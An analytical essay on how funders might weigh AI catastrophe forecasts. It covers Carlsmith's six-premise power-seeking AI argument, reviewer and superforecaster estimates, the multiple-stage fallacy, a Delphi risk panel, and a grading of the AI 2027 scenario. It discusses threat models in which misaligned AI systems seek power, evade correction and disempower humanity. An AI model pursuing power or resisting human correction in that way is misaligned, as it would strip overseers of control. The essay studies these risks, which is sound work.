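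A funder who lists a few threat models and "something else" should expect to overestimate the listed threats in the same way. In the pruned diagram, people gave the remaining branches 86 percent when the correct figure was about 53, an overestimate by a factor of 1.6. If the 0.4 probability for T's threat is too high by the same factor, the right figure is about 0.25, which is low enough for G to overtake T if G covers the missing threats. General work is easy to undervalue because much of its benefit comes from threats that nobody has listed.

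Tetlock had some of his experts work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. The foxes, who found it easier to take many scenarios seriously, made larger errors than the hedgehogs.

### The same threat as a chain and as a list

The probability someone gives to a threat can therefore depend on how it is presented, even if they learn nothing new about AI. A list of routes to catastrophe unpacks catastrophe, while a chain of necessary steps unpacks safety, because the disaster could fail to happen at each step. Suppose the evidence that comes to mind gives catastrophe a support of 3 and safety a support of 7, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 30 percent. If a list of routes raises the support for catastrophe by half, the probability rises to 4.5/11.5, or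 39 percent. If a chain of steps instead raises the support for safety by half, the probability falls to 3/13.5, or 22 percent.

The direction of the error also depends on whether people do the arithmetic.

| Presentation | People combine the parts in their heads | People judge each part and calculate |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of steps | Too likely, because they stay close to the probability of a single step | Too unlikely, if they set the conditional probabilities too low (the multiple-stage fallacy) |
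| Several routes | Too unlikely, for the same reason as the chain | Too likely, because each named route attracts support of its own |

A funder can use this by asking for the probability both as an explicit chain and as an explicit list. Wang and colleagues note that averaging works best when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, which seldom happens because forecasters usually rely on similar methods and information. A chain and a list are more likely than most pairs to err in opposite directions. Someone who gets 8 percent from the chain and 35 percent from the list at least learns that her opinion is not robust, and she can then look for a missing route or a step she judged too harshly.

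### From quick questions to decisions about AI

Almost all of these studies used questions whose answers became known, usually within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and researchers could see which methods worked. Most questions also had a base rate, such as how often governments fall or how fast a series has grown. Claims about an AI catastrophe have neither a quick answer nor a base rate. Tetlock's results suggest that this difference matters, since hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts, but his experts weren't forecasting events without precedent.

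The scoring also limits the effect of extreme views because it uses probabilities, which can't exceed 100 percent. One person among ten therefore can't raise an even average by more than 10 points, whereas estimates of the stakes in decisions about AI have no upper limit. No competition tested what to do when, under one model, a project is 10^10 times as valuable as another, which is the situation sandboxing is for. Karnofsky's comparison with a coding error may be right, but none of these results tests it.

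These experiments also measured how accurate beliefs were, whereas Karnofsky's claim is about decisions. More accurate beliefs don't always change a decision. For example, if a better estimate lowers the probability of T's threat from 0.4 to 0.35, the grant still goes to T. Clemen advised people to check whether their decision is sensitive to the forecast before combining forecasts.

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that scored both forecasts and investments, with $300,000 in prizes. Twelve times, at four-week intervals, each team chose investments from 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds and gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in each fifth of the ranking. The organisers found no clear connection between forecast accuracy and risk-adjusted investment results. On average, the best forecasters built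 rather inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Even among the top teams, forecasting rank explained only about 10 percent of the variation in investment rank.

This makes it harder to infer good decisions from good forecasts, whichever style of thinking produced them. But markets are an especially hard case, because prices already reflect most of what forecasters know. A year of returns also depends heavily on luck, so twelve rounds might not reveal a real link between foresight and profit.

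## One AI threat model put to reviewers and forecasters

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a clear example of sequence thinking about AI. Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke one misalignment threat model into six premises and gave each a probability. More than thirty people have since given their own probabilities for the same premises, so readers can see which premises people disagree about.

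### Six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He asks whether, by 2070, they will cause an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

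| Premise | Main way it could fail | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | AI progresses more slowly | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Collections of specialised systems do the same work | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | Training against visible power-seeking works well enough | 40% | 20.8% |
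| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Smaller incidents provoke a response first | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | People contain the damage | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | The AI systems create a good future anyway | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. His central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and his low and high guesses for the premises, when multiplied, give a range of about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent, without new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only a seventh, for example from 65 to 74 percent or from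 40 to 46 percent, would almost double the product to 10 percent.

Carlsmith's table has no line for two of his doubts. The whole picture seems to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he suspects that such visions are generally wrong. He also talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He says he tried to work these outside views into the probabilities, though only hazily. GiveWell's staff similarly correct the inputs of their models, but they publish the corrections, while a reader of Carlsmith's table can't tell how much his doubts changed the probabilities.

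### The multiple-stage fallacy

A product of six probabilities is only as reliable as the probabilities themselves. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned against the whole procedure of multiplying stage probabilities. His example was an estimate Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives about 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2.

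By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver probably went wrong in the conditional probabilities. If Trump got through four stages, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had believed, so his chances at the remaining two should have been higher as well. People know this in principle, but they change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

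The entry gives other causes too. A listed stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention. People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100 percent. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95 percent, the outcome has about a 60 percent chance, but someone who cautiously writes 80 percent for each step gets 11 percent. A sceptic who wants a low number can always add more stages.

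One upset proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence, although some of it may reflect news that nobody had in August. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) describes a different failing. By January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's rules to favour him, but Silver's site had committed to the stage theory, which was then awkward to abandon.

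Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in this way. Kaufman defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* because Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had decided how high the probability must be for him to sign up, so he had little motive to be sceptical. In his view, listing the steps makes people think about everything that has to go right. The formula is sound, since the probability of several things all happening is the product of the conditional probabilities. Any error is in the numbers people put into it.

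Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried to test for it. In an appendix he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He also rewrote it as an argument that humanity will be fine, and got about 95 percent. The agreement with his six-premise estimate is weak evidence, as he admits, because he was used to the six premises by then. He also noted that a short argument can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. Replying to a critic under his online announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that giving up on decomposition was no solution.

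### Twelve invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) links to twelve. Two are anonymous, one by a software engineer on an AI research team and the other by an academic computer scientist. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told reviewers that rough probabilities would do, since even those are better than words like "plausible".

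Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and the engineer. This table shows their answers in percent and the product calculated from them.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall figure given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
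| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |

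Nate Soares of MIRI merged some of the premises and arrived at more than 77 percent. That is almost four million times Thorstad's figure.

Eight of the nine overall figures match the products, probably because the reviewers multiplied, so the match isn't an independent check. Kokotajlo's overall figure is 50% higher than his product. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he also thought he should defer a little to people more pessimistic than himself, which is an outside view. Comparing a total with its parts can show that someone's estimates are inconsistent, but it can't show whether consistent estimates are correct. Thorstad's and Lifland's estimates are both consistent, yet their overall figures differ by a factor of more than a million.

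The third and fifth premises, about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the damage, matter most. Kokotajlo's product is 108 times Garfinkel's. The third premise contributes a factor of 5 to that ratio, the fifth 3.2, the first (about timing) 2.6, and the other three together 2.6. Thorstad's figure also depends on the third and fifth premises. If he had used Carlsmith's probabilities for those two and kept his own for the rest, he would have got 0.7 percent.

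The philosopher David Wallace and the engineer both gave 2 percent, but for opposite reasons. Wallace put only a 10 percent chance on APS systems by 2070, but a 95 percent chance on major damage if the first three premises hold. The engineer put 90 percent on the systems arriving and 10 percent on major damage. If fast progress persuaded Wallace to adopt the engineer's timing, the product of his first five figures would rise from 1.7 to 15 percent. The same progress would barely change the engineer's estimate, because the engineer already expects it. Wallace's estimate is therefore far less robust to news about AI progress, which a funder who saw only the two totals would not know.

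### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. The 21 superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. The table gives their final medians.

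| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians imply a 42 percent chance that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 percent, and his multiply to 25 percent. The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of 8 in this gap. The superforecasters agreed that companies may well build dangerous systems that are hard to align, but expected people to stop these systems long before they took over.

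This changes the value of a given piece of work. If better emergency procedures took two percentage points off the probability of the fifth premise, they would remove a twentieth of the total risk on Carlsmith's figures and two fifths on the superforecasters'. If they instead halved that probability, they would halve the total risk on both sets of figures, and the two sides would disagree only about how much priority this threat deserves compared with others.

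The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1 percent is about five times the product of their medians. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, which the survey included a question about. But using medians can also produce such a gap, even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives them 90 and 20 percent, the second 20 and 90, and the third 20 and 20. The medians multiply to 4 percent, but the median of the three products is 18 percent.

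Other answers from the same group are harder to reconcile. They estimated a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, which is higher than their 1 percent estimate for 2070, perhaps because it covers another 130 years. They also thought APS systems were twice as likely as general intelligence by 2070. The definitions differ, so this isn't a contradiction, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

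He lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away. He also thought the sixth premise was largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill has little bearing. But he said the result, and the fact that market prices don't seem to reflect explosive growth from AI, had made him more sceptical of his own view. A cluster thinker would also have taken these outside views into account, but given them more weight.

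### Many routes to one end

Soares objected in his review that Carlsmith had treated disaster as the outcome that needs many things to happen, when survival is the one that does. This choice can decide the answer. If disaster requires four steps and each has a 70 percent chance, the probability of disaster is 24 percent. If survival requires four such steps, such as noticing the danger, agreeing to act, finding a method that works and getting everyone to use it, the probability of survival is 24 percent and the probability of disaster is 76 percent. Lifland similarly objected that the report focuses on how people avoid catastrophe when it should focus on how they reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

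Yudkowsky and Soares developed this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They think it is similarly safe to predict that a superhuman AI with goals its makers didn't choose would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say how. On this view, refuting any particular story about how it happens gives little reason to think the risk is lower.

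One reply is that a list of routes can mislead as badly as a chain. If ten routes to disaster are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, the total is 65 percent. If the routes all depend on the same few facts, so that either all are open or none is, the total is 10 percent. If the routes are independent but someone has rounded each chance up from 3 percent to 10, the true total is 26 percent. People who want a high number can add routes, just as Yudkowsky's motivated sceptic adds stages.

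The routes in the book all require that somebody builds the system, that its goals are wrong, and that people fail to correct it in time. Their combined probability therefore can't exceed the probability that all three premises are true, however many routes there are. The ice cube analogy is a poor guide here because predictions from physics have held for every other ice cube, while the claim that humans would lose rests on argument.

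The reviewers' main dispute is over whether people could correct the system. Carlsmith thinks that if capabilities grow gradually, early failures could prompt recalls, laws and international agreements, and he cites nuclear power as a technology that accidents held back. One reviewer compared a misaligned AI to a powerful hostile state, which other states keep in check. Soares replied that he expects governments and companies to respond badly to warnings. He also thinks a system can do enormous damage and still be stopped only within a narrow range of ability, so a useful warning may never come.

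This dispute affects the choice between targeted and general work. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, closing one lowers the total risk only from 65 to 61 percent. Someone who holds the many-routes view should spend little on any single route and try to affect what the routes have in common, which is why MIRI wants a treaty. If disaster instead requires every step in a chain to occur, preventing one step is enough, and a programme aimed at the easiest step to prevent could be the best use of the money.

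### From single numbers to distributions

A separate objection to Carlsmith's table is that it gives each premise a single number when an honest estimate would be a range. David Froolow's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) replaced these numbers with distributions drawn from many people's estimates and ran the argument as a simulation. He borrowed the approach from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other civilisations. Froolow found that the risk in most simulated worlds is much lower than the mean, because a minority of very dangerous worlds pull the mean up.

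An invented case shows why. Suppose a funder thinks each of six premises has a true probability of either 10 or 90 percent, with both equally likely. Her best single estimate for each premise is 50 percent, and multiplying the six gives 1.6 percent. If she instead keeps both possible values for each premise and treats the premises as independent, the mean is still 1.6 percent, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. But in the median case, three premises are at 10 percent and three at 90, so the risk is 0.07 percent. There is a 1 in 64 chance that all six are at 90 percent, which makes the risk 53 percent, and this case accounts for more than half of the mean.

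Replacing point estimates with ranges therefore doesn't by itself lower the expected risk, but it shows that the risk in a typical world can be lower than the average across possible worlds. A funder who compares expected values should judge projects by how they would do in the dangerous worlds, since most of the expected harm is there. She also has a strong reason to fund research into whether ours is one of them.

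Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, which raises the mean of their overall estimates. For the nine reviewers with complete answers, averaging the estimates for each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each reviewer's estimates first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 percent. The median product is 3.5 percent. A simulation that drew each premise's estimate from a randomly chosen reviewer would lose this correlation and understate the mean.

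The result also depends on how the funder averages the estimates. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which for these nine products gives 1.3 percent. Leaving out Thorstad would raise that to about 5 percent, but would raise the ordinary mean only from 11.2 to 12.6 percent. The geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain that the danger is absent, while the ordinary mean gives it to people who think the danger is large. Neither method limits both, so sandboxing one person's extreme answer requires the funder to decide which extreme to distrust.

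### Disagreement that survives discussion

Carlsmith's reviewers considered one threat, but a funder also has to compare threats. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular dangers made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. In this table, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

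| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters (median) | Domain experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8 percent, close to their figure for an AI catastrophe. A funder who relied on their forecasts would have little reason to favour either risk on probability alone.

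It isn't clear how much the two groups argued. One participant later wrote that there was barely any arguing in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters hadn't engaged with the case for AI risk in any depth. The institute also found that the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When it asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was a few percent. When it asked for one chance in some number, alongside examples of rare events, the typical answer was below one in ten million. People who have never thought about such a risk have no settled estimate, so their answers depend on the scale they are given. Specialists' answers may be steadier, but they too have to put a number on a belief that no past event has tested.

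In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close about a twentieth of the gap.

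The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon and how abruptly AI could do this, and whether people would have time to adapt. For a funder, this affects whether to prioritise urgent technical work or lasting institutions.

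This kind of exercise can locate a disagreement, show that it isn't a misunderstanding and rule out some explanations for it. It can't settle which group is right, because the events in question haven't happened. The superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions, and the experts know more about AI but were selected partly because they were worried about the danger. A funder can take both facts into account, but she again has to guess how much weight to give each.

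### A panel on 24 risks

The threat models in these tournaments were broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are.

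| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

These figures are far higher than the tournament's, mostly because the threshold for catastrophe is far lower. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, which would count as catastrophic here but is less than a sixth of the loss his fourth premise requires. Dividing 100 points among five boxes may also encourage people to put a few points in the last box. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more, but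 Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel about the total.

The experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical base rate. When all the experts could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Another weakness is that the severity ranking compares the opinions of different panels, because each expert rated only the risks in their own field. The number of raters ranged from 34 to 163.

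The averages for the top five risks could support hedging. With equal stakes and logarithmic returns, the best split would range from 24 percent for dangerous capabilities to 14 percent for false information. Even with constant returns, an even split would lose only 16 percent of the expected value of funding the top risk alone. But five experts could produce similar averages for five threats either because each is unsure which matters most or because each is certain of a different one. The best split for a funder who must decide today is the same in both cases. In the second case, though, at least four of the experts are badly wrong, and finding out which ones before spending most of the money could be very valuable.

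The panel also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against it. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 17 to 7 percent for competition, from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17 to 9 percent for misalignment. These drops are the study's closest evidence of what work on the risks would achieve, but they are hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined, so each expert imagined different measures, and larger risks could fall by more points. A funder choosing between T and G would still have to guess whether either programme would be ready in time and work.

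## AI scenarios and panel forecasts compared with what happened

Carlsmith's reviewers and the experts on the Delphi panel estimated the risk of disasters that haven't happened, so nobody can check their estimates yet. But some forecasts of how fast AI would improve can now be checked. The most detailed are in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The scenario is one long chain of best guesses, and panels that combine many people's views have answered some of the same questions.

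### One story with dates

The group published AI 2027 in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. He and his co-author Eli Lifland had given the two highest totals among the nine reviewers who gave a number for all of Carlsmith's premises. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. It drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments.

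AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. By the end of 2027 its systems are better than people at everything. In one ending the company wrongly believes it has made them safe, and humanity dies. In a second ending, written later, people slow down and things go better.

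*AI 2027* describes its story as a best guess that aims for accuracy and isn't a recommendation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could go up to five times slower or faster than they described. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the story came out. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if that hypothesis is unlikely.

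A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at every step tends to move too fast, because a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose five things must happen in turn, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking 3 months and a 40 percent chance of taking 10. The most likely single sequence has no delays and lasts 15 months, but it has only an 8 percent chance of happening. The most likely total is 29 months, with two delays. AI 2027 took its year from forecasts of dates, not from a sum of steps, so this doesn't explain the choice of year, but readers who treat the scenario as a schedule may expect events too early.

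In the scenario, the danger comes from misaligned systems inside the leading company and from a race with China, whose spies want to steal the company's model weights. A best-guess planner who relied on this scenario would prioritise targeted work on detecting deceptive systems, protecting the weights and slowing the race, all within about two years.

### How the first year went

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table gives some of the results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems. The time horizon, a measure from the non-profit AI tester METR, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate.

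| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| 80% time horizon follows the published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |
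| 80% time horizon follows the model behind the graph | 104% of the predicted pace |

The last two rows differ because the graph the authors had published contained an error.

The authors averaged their categories of prediction and found that AI had moved at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace, and they settled on about 65. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They trusted the lower figure more because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. They later put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. As with Karnofsky's perspectives, the answer depends on how the evidence is grouped before it is weighed.

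At 65 percent of the pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long. The authors calculated that the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, published the objection that these figures rest mostly on benchmarks and data centres rather than on what AI does in real work. On the measure closest to real work, how much AI speeds up software research, the pace was only 17 percent. One of the scenario's authors replied that this score was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The group had some reason to do so, since open-source developers in METR's randomised trial took longer over their tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's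 technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but that was their own impression.

### The model behind the date

The scenario's dates came partly from a mathematical model of the time horizon. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the modeling, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the time horizon in the model becomes infinite after 50 months.

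| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, so under the 10 percent assumption, starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter can delay the result by only 11 months. titotal found that the starting point made surprisingly little difference to the model's output, which depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on the data. He also pointed out that a graph the authors had shared did not show the curve their model used. They later corrected for this error in their grading.

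The forecasters assumed that the curve would bend upwards. They reasoned that a competent person can work on a project of any length, so a system as able as a person should have no finite time horizon. This is a fair argument that the curve bends, but it doesn't establish when. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list the disagreement about this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of their own method, since different views of it lead to vastly different dates. People inside the project had disagreed from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coding systems to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

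An older chain of estimates erred in the opposite direction, forecasting progress that was too slow. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had estimated when powerful AI would arrive from the amount of computation it would need. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who also helped to write AI 2027. According to the retrospective, Cotra's estimates of spending and of the price of computation held up well, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make computation go 30 percent further each year, when the true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so this one input put the result off by a factor of 65. She had said it was the input she was least sure of. Karnofsky's complaint about cryonics, that one bad link can ruin a chain, fits both models.

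### Nineteen months of revisions

The scenario's authors have published their forecasts often enough for readers to check how robust they are.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
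| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't exact comparisons, but the dates moved later by years and then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how far AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward after three months of new evidence. By August the group, which wrote the best-known single story about AI, had begun to use several perspectives. It was also estimating the date from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and from companies' revenue, because it no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone.

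The November revision followed a METR report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind only about a 4 percent chance. The group had forecast faster progress than occurred in 2025, but had apparently underestimated progress in 2026.

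METR's uncertainty is wide enough to reverse that conclusion. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3x and 3x, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, so at the low end AI contributed a speed-up of about 1.24x. In the story, AI makes algorithms improve 50 percent faster in early 2026. Algorithms account for about half of all progress, so the overall speed-up is about 1.25x. If the two measures are comparable, then at the low end of METR's range reality is more than half a year behind the story.

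Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

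Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's researchers also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so they and Naam could both be right about different things. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

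Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that people were treating the earliest date as the baseline. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should the decisive events come later.

### What the panels expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions about AI that have since been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This table shows the probability that each group gave to the result that occurred. MATH is a set of competition questions, MMLU is a set of exam questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

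| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
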